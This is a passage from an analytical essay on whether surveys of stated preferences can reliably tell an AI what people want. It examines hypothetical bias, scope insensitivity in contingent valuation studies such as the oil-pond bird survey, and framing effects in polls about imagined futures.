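No accepted theory explains all this, but there are several plausible causes, and more than one may be at work.

The simplest explanation is that a respondent who says she would pay $50 doesn't have to pay it, so she has little reason to check her budget or think hard. If she believes that someone will act on the survey, she may also have a reason to mislead. Haghani and colleagues give the example of drivers who oppose a new toll road and claim that they would avoid it. Someone who wants a new park might overstate what she would pay, hoping that other people will fund it.

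People may also want to look good, to the interviewer or to themselves. This would explain inflated promises to good causes, and perhaps the effect of the charity's letterhead in Montana. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Atozou and colleagues found a similar median ratio for public goods (1.39) and private ones (1.41), and wanting to look good gives people little reason to say they would buy yogurt.

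Unfamiliarity is another possible cause of hypothetical bias. Psychologists have found that people are poor at predicting how they will act in a state of mind they aren't in, such as hunger or fear, and answering a survey about something new requires such a prediction. If this is right, the bias should be small for familiar things, but the evidence is mixed. Murphy and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment by Dickie, Fisher and Gerking in which people's stated values for pints of strawberries agreed with what they paid, but other economists who re-examined the data put the average overstatement at 58 percent.

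Finally, many people aren't sure what they would do. Someone who thinks she would probably donate may tick "yes" on a form but keep her money when the request is real. Haghani and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Champ and others in which stated donations were well above real ones, but the difference wasn't significant among people who were very certain of their answer. Much of the bias in that experiment seems to have come from counting "probably" as "yes", so some researchers now ask people how certain they are.

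### Surveys that matched real votes

Surveys have done well in some criterion tests. Local referendums are especially useful for these tests because researchers can survey people about a proposal and then see how the town votes on it. Christian Vossler and Joe Kerkvliet (2003) did this in Corvallis, Oregon, and Robert Johnston (2006) published a similar comparison from Rhode Island. In both places, the survey answers matched the binding vote. Because ballots are secret, such studies can only compare groups and can't show that each person voted as they had said they would. But a survey that is accurate for the group is good enough for most purposes, including learning what people want from AI.

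Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used an even more demanding benchmark, the referendums that some Swiss municipalities once held on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. They showed survey respondents profiles of invented applicants with varying characteristics and asked whom they would accept. They then compared each characteristic's effect on support in the survey with its effect in the real votes.

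The best version of the survey showed two applicants side by side. Its estimates of how much each characteristic changed support for an applicant were, on average, within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real referendums. This is impressive because people have a motive to hide prejudice from a researcher. The other versions did less well, so the format of the question mattered. Even a survey that gets these effects right could overstate how many applicants people would accept.

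*Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) lists several other studies in which carefully designed hypothetical questions predicted real choices or gave similar estimates of people's preferences, although it adds that concerns about systematic bias remain. Together with the low medians in the meta-analyses, these studies show that what people say has a fair amount to do with what they do.

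The successful votes had several things in common. They concerned a familiar kind of decision about the voters' own town and its residents. The real choice was coming soon or had already happened, and people could tell roughly what a yes or no would lead to. Researchers could also copy the real question almost exactly in the survey.

### Described futures have no real choice to compare with

None of this holds for a choice between a world of guaranteed jobs and a world of guaranteed incomes. Calculating the ratio requires dividing by a real value, and there isn't one for described futures. Researchers therefore can't estimate how large the bias is, or even whether people overstate or understate their preferences.

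In a Blue Rose poll, 59 percent of Americans rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. They gave up nothing by saying so. In a real choice, rejecting it might mean giving up medical treatments or a higher income, and some of them might then accept it. But some of those who didn't object in the poll might also object to such a world if they actually faced it. Both are plausible, and no existing data show which is right.

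Haghani and colleagues describe a milder form of this difficulty with self-driving cars. Many surveys have asked what people would pay for one, but the reviewers doubt that the usual tests could measure the bias in the answers. They suggest questioning people straight after a test drive and comparing them with people who haven't had one. People can't try out a whole future society in this way. Parts of an imagined future may have real counterparts, such as lottery winners who no longer need to work, but these winners still live among people who do.

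It isn't clear what real choice these surveys could be compared with, because an individual can decide to donate $25 but can't decide what kind of world everyone will live in. The nearest equivalent is a referendum, which is mildly encouraging, since surveys have predicted some referendums well. But a vote on the future of civilisation would presumably follow years of argument, and many people would change their minds. If the result differed from today's surveys, we couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to hypothetical bias.

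### Borrowing a correction

Correcting the answers with a factor from other goods can give very different results depending on the factor chosen, even for an ordinary valuation survey. Murphy and colleagues mention a factor of two, which they attribute to NOAA. The median household in the Exxon Valdez study would have paid $31. Dividing by the median ratio of 1.35 gives about $23, and dividing by the mean of 2.60 gives about $12. The meta-analyses don't settle which factor is right for Alaska, since their findings differ on what makes the bias larger.

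The obstacles are worse for imagined futures. Every ratio in these collections comes from something researchers could actually sell, provide or collect money for, so applying one to an imagined future means assuming that the bias stays the same far outside the range of the evidence. That assumption is probably wrong if unfamiliarity causes much of the bias.

Most answers about futures aren't sums of money either, so dividing them by two makes little sense. When 65 percent reject a world without work and 20 percent welcome it, halving both figures would leave more than half the public without an opinion and wouldn't change the ratio between the two sides. Murphy and colleagues excluded studies that reported only the share of people saying yes, partly because a ratio of shares means something different from a ratio of dollars.

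### Whether the ranking survives

Hypothetical bias may not matter for ranking options if it inflates them all by the same proportion, but uneven bias can reverse their order. Suppose people would really value a jobs world at 10 and an incomes world at 12. If they double both in a survey, they say 20 and 24, and the incomes world still ranks first. If they want to seem hard-working, they might double the jobs world but raise the incomes world only by half. They would then say 20 and 18, and the jobs world would rank first.

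Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, shows that the usual tests for hypothetical bias can't tell whether it distorts the difference between two conditions. For example, researchers may want to know how much more people will pay for a food with a sustainability label. If hypothetical questions raise the stated price by $1 with or without the label, the survey measures the label's value correctly. If they raise it by $1 without the label and $3 with it, the survey overstates the label's value by $2. A test that uses only the unlabelled food finds a bias of $1 in both cases. To learn whether the difference is biased, researchers have to vary both the label and whether people actually pay in the same experiment, and few have done so.

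Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that did vary two things at once. In one, people chose whether to buy yogurt, either from pictures and labels or in a virtual-reality supermarket. They were 18 percentage points more likely to buy when no money changed hands. The bias in the effect of virtual reality was less than a third as large, and could have been zero. In another, people divided five euros between themselves and a stranger. They gave away over nine percentage points more when the money was imaginary. The bias in the effect of describing the choice as "giving" instead of "taking" was even larger and ran in the opposite direction, but that estimate is very imprecise. In the third, which tested whether an arbitrary number sways people's guesses, the bias in the number's effect was close to zero.

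These results show that the size of the average bias can't be used to judge whether a ranking is sound. They don't show that rankings are usually wrong, and the Swiss study is good evidence that surveys can get differences right.

There are reasons to doubt that the bias is the same for every imagined future. A world of guaranteed jobs resembles the present, while a world run by superintelligence is unlike anything people have known, so any error that comes from unfamiliarity should be larger for the second. Some futures also sound more respectable than others, which may lead people to overstate their support for them. Even a bias that was the same for every imagined future would distort comparisons with keeping things as they are, which people know from experience. An AI that relied on such a comparison might change far too much or far too little.

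Hypothetical bias is less likely to reverse a large lead than a small one. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 52 percent chose the jobs society and 39 percent the incomes society. That lead would disappear if seven in every hundred respondents switched from jobs to incomes when faced with the real choice. To overturn the American majority against a world without work, 23 in every hundred would have to switch from rejecting it to welcoming it. That is more than the 18-point shift in the yogurt experiment, though people might misjudge a world without work by more than they misjudge yogurt.

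## Scope insensitivity: when a hundred times more changes nothing

The second premise, that people's answers track magnitude, could fail even if the first held perfectly. Suppose a man says he would pay $20 to clean up one lake, and says $20 again when asked about a hundred lakes. If he actually pays in both cases, his answers contain no hypothetical bias, but an AI can learn almost nothing from them about how much better a hundred clean lakes are than one. This is the scope insensitivity that worried the NOAA panel. Economists look for it with a scope test, in which one group of people values a smaller amount of a good and a separate group values a larger amount.

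Diminishing value and embedding can both look like scope insensitivity. Diminishing value means that each additional unit is worth less. A family with no bread will pay more for its first loaf than for its tenth, so we shouldn't expect it to pay a hundred times as much for a hundred loaves as for one. In embedding, people value a part about as highly as the whole, but value the same part much less if they start from the whole. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, cite an experiment by Kemp and Maxwell on protecting the Alaskan coast from oil spills. People who considered this protection on its own valued it at $85. When people first valued environmental protection in general and then divided up the sum, Alaska's share was 29 cents.

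Diminishing value is perfectly reasonable. Embedding is harder to defend, because the coast is the same in both questions.

### Birds in oil ponds

The best-known failure of a scope test is the bird survey that the 1993 panel cited. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues ran it at the Research Triangle Institute with money from Exxon and reported it in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992). Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass and that the result surprised him.

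Shoppers at two malls filled in a questionnaire about the ducks and geese that migrate through the middle of the United States. They read that oil and gas drilling in Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico had left more than 250,000 ponds of oily waste, and that birds mistake the ponds for fresh water, land on them and drown. The government was considering a rule that would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, which would raise the price of petrol and most other things. Shoppers were reminded of their income and expenses, then asked for the most their household would agree to pay each year for the netting. One group read that the netting would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

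The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in all three groups. Each group had between 281 and 288 people after the researchers excluded about 29 percent of the answers, mostly because they contained no number or rejected the question.

A single figure can express how strongly such answers respond. The scope elasticity is roughly the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when the amount rises by 1 percent:

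E = ln(W₂ / W₁) / ln(Q₂ / Q₁)

Here W₁ and W₂ are the sums people would pay for the amounts Q₁ and Q₂. An elasticity E of 1 means that people would pay a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many birds, and 0 means that the number makes no difference. For 2,000 and 200,000 birds, E is ln(88/80) / ln(100), or about 0.02. At that rate, doubling the number of birds adds 1.4 percent to what people would pay.

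Other surveys have also produced low figures. The comparisons below, apart from the birds, come from examples that Kahneman and colleagues collected.

| What people valued | Increase in amount | Increase in willingness to pay | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 |
| Protected wilderness areas in four western states | 57 times | 1.28 times | 0.06 |
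| Lower risk from chlorinated drinking water | about 600 times | about 4 times | 0.22 |
| Non-fatal road injuries prevented in Britain | 3 times | 1.29 times | 0.23 |

Diminishing value could in principle explain the bird results, but the decline would have to be extraordinarily steep. The average household would have to value the first 2,000 birds at 4 cents each and the next 198,000 at 0.004 cents each. It is hard to see why a household would care a thousand times less about each later bird.

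Suppose an AI treated the dollar figures in these answers as scores for how good each outcome is. This is only an illustration, because willingness to pay doesn't really measure that. One programme is certain to save 2,000 birds, which scores 80. A second has a 90 percent chance of saving 200,000 birds, which scores 88, and otherwise saves none, so its expected score is 0.9 × 88 = 79.2. The AI would pick the first programme, saving 2,000 birds instead of an expected 180,000. It would pick the second only if the chance of success were above about 91 percent, whereas an AI that valued every bird equally would pick it at anything above 1 percent.

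That choice depends on a difference of 0.8 points, which is far smaller than the sampling error. Desvousges and colleagues also fitted statistical models to the answers, and one of the more responsive models gives averages of $76 and $117. With those figures, the AI would take the gamble at 90 percent, but it would still choose saving 2,000 birds for certain over a 60 percent chance of saving 200,000.

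### What the shoppers read

The shoppers have a good defence. They read both the number of birds and the share of the population it represented. For 2,000 birds this was "much less than 1%" of the 8.5 million on that migration route, for 20,000 it was "less than 1%", and for 200,000 it was about 2 percent. Carson argues that many professional ecologists would also have given much the same answer for all three numbers, because none of these losses threatens the population. The economist Michael Hanemann later repeated the survey in the same kind of setting but told one group that 1 percent of the birds were at risk and another group 10 percent. The group told 10 percent was willing to pay clearly more.

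This makes the shoppers look more sensible, but it also makes their answers harder to use. The true shares were about 0.02 and 2.4 percent, which differ by a factor of a hundred, as the numbers of birds do, and "much less than 1%" doesn't convey that. The defence also implies that people were valuing the survival of the flocks and not the lives of individual birds. Someone could describe a future in which 10 million people live in misery and add, correctly, that this is little more than 0.1 percent of humanity. If respondents then gave it little weight, we couldn't tell whether they judged the misery to be minor or just reacted to a small percentage.

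### Dollars as a rating scale

Kahneman thinks that flat answers have a deeper cause than wording. He and his colleagues argue that reading about the oil ponds calls up a picture of a typical case, perhaps an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and that this picture arouses a feeling. The respondent then expresses the strength of that feeling on whatever scale the survey provides, in this case dollars. The number of birds has no effect unless something draws attention to it. On this view, a respondent who answers $80 is expressing an attitude, much like someone who picks "very important" on a rating scale, rather than reporting what they would trade for the birds. The answer therefore needn't follow the rules that economists expect of preferences.

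In one study, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged a total of 37 problems, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon, each with a proposed remedy. Some visitors said how much they would pay. Others rated their political support for the remedy, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. All four measures produced similar rankings of the problems, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. This fits the idea that naming a dollar amount is another way to express a feeling. But the rankings would also be similar if people were willing to pay more for things they think important, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

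Similar errors in judgments that don't involve money are stronger evidence. When people rate a painful experience afterwards, such as holding a hand in cold water or having a medical procedure, they give little weight to how long it lasted. They seem to judge it by a typical moment, and the ending strongly affects which moment they remember. Adding milder pain at the end can therefore make the whole experience seem less bad, although it contains more pain. An AI trying to improve such ratings could do so by prolonging people's pain, as long as the pain eased towards the end.

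When the same person judges several cases with different numbers, the numbers begin to affect the answers. But Kahneman and colleagues report that people then tend to add the effect of size when they ought to multiply. In one experiment, respondents decided how much of a $40 contribution to divert to an animal species in decline. A steeper decline raised the amount by about the same sum whether the species was popular or obscure. Applying this pattern to human lives would be badly wrong, because making a headache last a year longer would count as much as making torture last a year longer.

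Surveys that score items one at a time, as the Will matrix of Konya and colleagues does, can also mislead because people judge an item seen alone against others of its kind. When people rated a threat to coral reefs and a bone-marrow cancer among the elderly separately, they expected more satisfaction from helping the reefs (3.54 against 2.84). The threat to the reefs is serious for an ecological problem, while the cancer seemed fairly minor for a health problem. But people who had already seen the other problem gave the cancer 4.18 and the reefs 3.24. An AI that compared the two separate scores would favour the reefs, and most people who had thought about both would probably object.

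Kahneman and colleagues conclude that scope insensitivity is inevitable and that better questionnaires won't eliminate it. Supporters of contingent valuation have tested this prediction many times.

### Surveys that pass

In a 1997 review, Carson found 30 comparisons between separate groups in which people would pay significantly more for the larger good. Most of the goods had mainly passive-use value. Carson accepts that some surveys fail, especially those about small risks, which people also misjudge when they buy insurance. But he rejects the claim that the method can't detect scope.

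One of the most careful of these tests was about DDT and other chemicals on the seabed near Los Angeles. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996), in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?*, describe it as the first survey to follow the panel's guidelines and include a formal scope test. Interviewers visited 1,857 Californian homes and described a plan to help two kinds of birds and two kinds of fish breed normally again 45 years sooner. Another 953 households heard about a plan that would help only the two kinds of fish, and only 10 years sooner. Households were willing to pay almost twice as much for the larger plan.

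The birds were bald eagles and peregrine falcons, and the fish were white croaker and kelp bass. Kahneman and colleagues fairly object that people may just care more about eagles than about croaker, in which case the survey shows that they distinguish between animals but not that they respond to quantity. The larger plan also saved more years. Nobody can say how much more it should have been worth than the smaller one, and any significant increase would have counted as a pass.

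After the Deepwater Horizon spill, government trustees had another chance to do such a survey well. *Putting a value on injuries to natural assets* (Bishop, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) reported a national survey in which people voted on a programme that would prevent a similar accident but raise their taxes by a stated amount. Each person was told about either a smaller or a larger set of injuries, chosen at random, according to UC San Diego's *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion*. The smaller set included miles of oiled marsh and numbers of dead birds. Bishop and colleagues concluded that the answers were consistent with economic decisions and would support spending at least $17.2 billion on prevention. Kevin Boyle had also worked on the bird study for Exxon, so at least one economist helped produce evidence for both sides.

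As in California, though, the two versions differed in what they listed. When a longer list contains a shorter one, there is no single quantity to put into the elasticity formula. The test can show that people noticed the additional harm, but not that they gave it the right weight.

### Whether the response is large enough

The panel had asked for an adequate response to scope, but most researchers have tested for a statistically significant one. With a large enough sample, a survey could pass that test even if people valued 200,000 birds only 5 percent more than 2,000.

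In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) reviewed published scope tests to see whether the responses to scope were large enough. They could not tell for the vast majority of studies. They judged that the remaining three all fell short, including a survey by Chapman and others that had passed the ordinary scope test. They thought neither diminishing value nor the availability of substitutes could explain the shortfall.

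They favour an adding-up test, which compares the value of a package with the total value of its parts. Suppose a city could clean up a river and a lake. One group of residents would pay $100 for both, and a second group would pay $70 for the river alone. A third group imagines that the river cleanup is already going ahead and that they have paid $70 for it, then says how much more they would pay to add the lake. If the groups are alike, the third figure should be about $30. If it were $60, the parts would total $130 and the answers would fail the test.

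This design has the advantage of allowing for diminishing value. The lake on its own might well be worth $65 to people who mainly want one clean place to swim, but that wouldn't matter, because the third group values the lake as an addition to the river.

Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, ran such a test with procedures meant to encourage truthful answers, and the parts did not add up to the whole. But this result seems to depend on how one calculates the averages. Whitehead reanalysed the data with other standard methods, and in two of three estimates the sum of the parts was not statistically different from the whole. Desvousges, Mathews and Train replied that Whitehead had made a dozen mistakes. Whitehead (2024) conceded one, defended the others as mostly normal practice, and kept the conclusions of the reanalysis.

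The test is also open to criticism because the third group must imagine having received and paid for something that doesn't exist, which is a lot to ask. Carson points out that students failed an adding-up test with coffee and pizza, which they bought all the time. If people's choices in a café don't add up either, failing the test doesn't show that surveys are especially unreliable. This supports Carson's case that surveys are about as good as markets, but an AI that needs consistent scores would still lack them, because people's choices and their survey answers would both be inconsistent.

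In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) defended their survey, which had seemed to fall short, by arguing that critics had misread the situations described to respondents. They said that their study, read correctly, belongs with the vast majority in which nobody can judge whether the response was adequate. If they are right, the criticism fails, but nobody can claim that the survey met the stricter standard either.

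Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, proposes using elasticity to judge the size of the scope effect instead. A simulation gives the range of elasticities that simple models of willingness to pay would produce, and the estimates from several real surveys all fall inside it. This is reassuring for a government that wants to know whether a survey's answers make sense, but an AI would need a more exact estimate. If elasticities of 0.3 and 0.6 were both plausible, a benefit to a hundred times as many people could be worth about 4 or 16 times as much, a difference large enough to change many decisions.

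This evidence contradicts the strongest claim on each side. In good surveys, people's answers do change with scope, so insensitivity isn't inevitable. But hardly any of these surveys show that the answers change by the right amount, and the change has usually been weak when the good is a number of similar things, as with the birds.

### The last fifth of humanity

The amounts at stake in imagined futures are far larger than in any of these surveys. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how people respond to the largest of them. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They asked people whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between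 the second and third. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because killing everyone also prevents all future generations from existing.

Most people disagreed. In the basic version, fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80 percent of people dying to everyone dying was the greater loss. The share was considerably higher, at very roughly four or five in ten, in three other versions: one about the extinction of zebras, one in which people lost the ability to have children instead of dying, and one with a reminder of the long-term consequences, in particular that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from the larger. When participants were told that survival would lead to an extremely good future, about three-quarters judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

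The answers to the basic version fit the number of deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, 6.4 billion die in the first step and 1.6 billion more in the second, so anyone who counts only people alive today should say that the first is worse. Respondents seem not to have counted future people until the question brought them to mind. An AI that followed the public's answers would therefore have different priorities depending on which version it used. With the basic version, it would work hardest to keep most of the present population alive, and with the version that describes a good future, it would put more effort into making sure that somebody survived.

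Caviola and other colleagues looked at population size more directly in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), which reports nine experiments with nearly 6,000 people. Participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones, so they did give weight to numbers. But they cared about a population's average happiness as well as its total, and the two can conflict. Suppose 1,000 people all live at −100 on a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad. Adding 1,000 people at −80 raises the average to −90, while the total falls from −100,000 to −180,000. Participants tended to prefer adding suffering people when doing so raised the average. They gave more weight to the total when prompted to reflect.

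An AI that adopted the first of these responses might fill a miserable world with slightly less miserable people. I doubt many participants would have endorsed that, and the shift after reflection suggests some would have changed their minds.

### Multiplying instead of asking

Economists who work on large risks often avoid the problem by asking about small amounts and doing the multiplication themselves. Their usual tool is the value of a statistical life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

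Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this to a catastrophe caused by AI. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5 percent of national income each year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. A fuller model supports spending at least 1 percent a year in most of the cases Jones considers, even if it gives no weight to future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its income during the pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

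The arithmetic of this calculation fixes the elasticity with respect to the number of lives at exactly 1. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should spend much more to reduce the danger but questions this step. To use the standard figure, Jones has to assume that the loss of all human life is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, and societies may not be willing to pay on that basis.

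Chevalier's test case is asteroids, which could also kill everyone. The United States spent perhaps $3 billion over about a decade on finding them and learning to deflect them. By a rough estimate, this lowered the chance of an impact that wipes out the American population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. With 340 million Americans, that is about 4,080 expected lives saved, at around $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach would suggest for the same period.

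The figure depends on several guesses, such as how far the work has reduced the danger. It also reflects what Congress spent, which may differ from what the public would choose. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of Americans thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. Countries can also free-ride, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. So the low spending is weak evidence that people care less about extinction than the arithmetic implies. It does show that actual choices can be as unresponsive to scale as survey answers, so an AI couldn't avoid the problem by watching what people do.

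### An error or an opinion

Chevalier suggests that spending is low either because people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths or because they find very small probabilities hard to understand. Every flat answer in this section raises the similar question of whether people considered the number or overlooked it. An AI that follows their answers will fail them if they overlooked the number, but one that multiplies by the number will overrule them if they considered it and decided that it matters less than economists assume.

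Some answers that barely change with scope are clearly reasonable. A person may want ducks to go on existing without minding much how many there are. Someone may welcome a few more wolves but dread a great many. Carson adds that people often doubt whether a government can deliver a very large project, so they may offer little more for it than for a small one. He suggests listening with an open mind when respondents say a change in scope doesn't matter to them. Some philosophers hold that a world is better when its people are better off on average, and on that view adding more people at the same level of happiness makes the world neither better nor worse.

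Showing people both amounts together can help reveal whether they consider the number unimportant or have overlooked it. A woman who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and has decided that the number is unimportant should still offer about $80 for 200,000 when she sees the two numbers together. If she offers more, the number mattered to her, though her first answer didn't show it. People's answers usually do become more sensitive to number in such comparisons, and answers in the experiments on extinction and population size also shifted towards larger numbers when people had a reason to think about them. This suggests that much of the insensitivity is oversight. Oversight can't be the whole explanation, since many people kept their original view, and some of those who changed may have been guessing what the researchers wanted.

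In a foreword to the 2010 edition of the bird study, Boyle points out that people in a shop see the alternatives next to each other, whereas a scope test between separate groups checks for consistency among people who have each seen only one amount. Surveys that let respondents choose between several options do tend to show more sensitivity to scope. But Boyle notes that these surveys may also overstate what people would really pay by a larger margin, so a researcher who strengthens the second premise in this way may weaken the first.

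Side-by-side questions about imagined futures can at least show whether someone thinks a good world for 10 billion people is better than the same world for 10 million. They are much less likely to show how many times better that person thinks it is. Most people have never needed an opinion on that, but an AI that weighs risks to the whole population needs one to act.

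## Framing: one future, several answers

The shoppers in the bird survey read both a number of birds and a percentage of the flock, and many may have reacted to the percentage. If the questionnaire had given only the number, they might have answered differently about the same birds. That would be a framing effect, because only the description would have changed. The third premise depends on this not happening.

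The wording of a question can change people's answers even when the question is short and familiar. In one survey, 62 percent of people were against allowing public condemnation of democracy, but only 46 percent wanted to forbid it. Forbidding something is the same as not allowing it, so the answers of about one person in six seem to have depended on the verb.

In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people in 1981 to choose between two treatments for a disease that threatened 600 lives. One treatment had a certain result, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When people read that the first treatment would save 200 lives, 72 percent chose it. When others read that 400 people would die under it, 22 percent chose it.

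### When two descriptions are the same

These answers break the rule that the same thing should get the same answer however someone describes it. Two descriptions are equivalent if every situation that fits one also fits the other. If they aren't equivalent, the content has changed, and people have good reason to answer differently.

Writing two descriptions that pass this test is surprisingly hard. "Saves 200 lives" leaves open what happens to the other 400 people, and some of them might survive too. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that many people read the phrase as "at least 200", and that the effect went away when the wording was "exactly 200". So even in the textbook example, the effect may come partly from a difference in content.

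Descriptions of futures have this problem to a much greater degree. Konya and colleagues give each future f a score φ(h, f) for how well it fits the will of a person h. But a survey can only find out how she scores a description, d, and most descriptions fit a great many futures. A world without paid work might be one where everyone is rich and busy with hobbies, or one where everyone queues for rations. If she answers sensibly, her score for the description is an average over the futures she imagines:

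φ(h, d) = Σ φ(h, f) × Pₕ(f | d)

Here Pₕ(f | d) is how likely she thinks future f is, given the description. New wording can change how much she likes the same future, which is a framing effect. It can also lead her to imagine different futures, which is a reasonable response to different information. Her answer is still hard to use in that case, because it depends on her guesses about what the researcher left out. Konya and colleagues wanted to separate people's predictions from their wishes, but answers to a short description reflect both.

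Framing is a separate problem from hypothetical bias, because it affects real choices too. In a field experiment with a savings app, about 30 percent of new users signed up for a regular deposit when the app described it as $5 a day, and about 7 percent when it described the same amount as $150 a month. Even if a survey using the app's wording had predicted both figures perfectly, we still wouldn't know how much these people wanted to save.

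### Three ways out of necessary work

In *My hobby*, the blogger leogao (2026) describes paying an online polling company to put unusual questions to Americans. One was whether the world would be better or worse if everyone could work on whatever they liked, for as long as they liked, and still live well, while robots did anything nobody wanted to do. Only 51 percent were in favour.

This was far below the 80 percent or more that leogao had expected. The robots may have made people think of losing their jobs, so a second version had the goods appear by magic, without being taken from anyone. Support fell to 38 percent. A third version dropped both the magic and the freedom from work, and asked whether it would be good if everyone earned ten times as much as now, after inflation. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

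| What the question described | In favour | Against | Neither | In favour, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots do the unwanted work | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |
| Goods appear by magic | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Everyone earns ten times more | 39% | 19% | 42% | 67% |

Among all respondents, support for the robots is well ahead, and support for magic and money is level. Among people who took a side, robots and money are level and magic is behind. Anyone turning these polls into scores would have to decide how to count the undecided, and that decision would change the order.

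The robots and the tenfold income are different futures, so a gap between people's answers about them is not evidence of a framing effect. If everyone earned ten times more, most people would still have to go to work, and someone who cares about being better off than her neighbours would gain nothing. She might also doubt that the money would buy ten times as much, even though the question allowed for inflation.

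The robot and magic versions are more alike. In both, people live well and are free to do what they like, so someone who cares only about the life people would lead should give the same answer to each. Some people might reasonably worry about depending on robots, or about who controls them, which should make the magic version more popular, but it was 13 points less popular. Some may have taken the word "magic" to mean the question was a joke or a trick, and that would be a problem of disbelief rather than framing. The result therefore doesn't prove that people's answers broke the rule, but it does show that a change meant to remove an objection can lose more support than it gains.

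Readers can't check these figures, because the polling company's terms forbid customers to name it alongside their results and there is no published dataset. The respondents were people who answer online polls for rewards, weighted to resemble the American population. Each question seems to have gone to between 200 and 500 of them. At that size, a gap of 13 points is unlikely to be chance, but the one-point gap between magic and money could easily be.

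The first version's result is also hard to reconcile with the larger Blue Rose poll, in which most Americans rejected a world without work. Both questions could involve the same technology, but leogao's described a good life in which people were free to work on things they cared about, whereas "a world without work" may suggest idleness or poverty. A person could consistently welcome the first and reject the second. An AI deciding whether to automate the economy would get opposite answers from the two polls, and it could not tell from the percentages that the respondents had pictured different worlds.

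In the table that Konya and colleagues propose, each of these descriptions would have its own column of scores. Filling in the table wouldn't settle which column an AI should use when it considers a future that fits several descriptions.

### A change that should have mattered

The same series of polls includes the opposite result, where changing the content barely changed the answers. *My hobby* reports that 66 percent of respondents would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds at any time. Another 14 percent would not, and 20 percent weren't sure. Respondents could also write down their worries, which were mainly overpopulation and inequality. So leogao ran another version in which both problems had been solved, and the answers were almost exactly the same.

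To leogao, this suggests that people object because of a general feeling about living forever that has little to do with any specific problem. There are other explanations. Respondents were asked whether they would choose endless life for themselves, and one more person hardly adds to overpopulation, so those who worried about it may have said yes anyway. Two-thirds had already said yes, so at most a third could change their answer to yes, and some of those had religious objections that the new version didn't address. Others may not have believed that anyone could solve inequality.

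The personal wording probably matters a lot. When leogao asked whether technology to extend healthy, youthful life should be a top priority for humanity, 35 percent said yes and 35 percent said no. These answers are compatible with the first answers, since a person might take the treatment and still want the government to spend its money on schools. But someone reporting whether the public favours a future without ageing could cite either set of answers.

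The person who writes a survey question doesn't fully control its wording. The polling company reviewed the questions beforehand and disliked a clause saying that people could die at any time, so it was replaced with a milder promise that they could change their minds. Some readers may take the two to mean the same thing, but others may have pictured going back to ordinary ageing, which is a less frightening way to opt out.

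### What people assume when nobody tells them

Researchers can measure how people fill the gaps in a description by filling one of the gaps themselves. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) did this in a May 2024 survey, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, of a sample of American adults and researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each respondent imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, the ability to perceive and feel things from its own point of view. They then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

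One group read nothing more. Another read that the company had safeguards to make negative or painful experiences less likely for the AI. A third read that there were no such safeguards.

| Average support | Safeguards not mentioned | Safeguards in place | No safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 0.52 | 0.54 | −0.60 |
| American public | 0.04 | 0.25 | −0.70 |

The AI researchers gave almost the same answer when safeguards weren't mentioned as when they were told safeguards were in place. The public's answers differed more between these two versions, but the gap of 0.21 could be due to chance. In both groups, support fell sharply when people were told there were no safeguards. Sixty percent of the public then opposed the project, compared with 34 percent when safeguards weren't mentioned.

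One way to read these numbers is to apply the formula for scoring a description. If the AI researchers score a project with safeguards at 0.54 and one without at −0.60, an average of 0.52 corresponds to a belief that the company was about 98 percent likely to have safeguards. For the public, the same calculation gives about 78 percent. On this reading, people assumed the company was behaving responsibly, and the researchers assumed it with more confidence.

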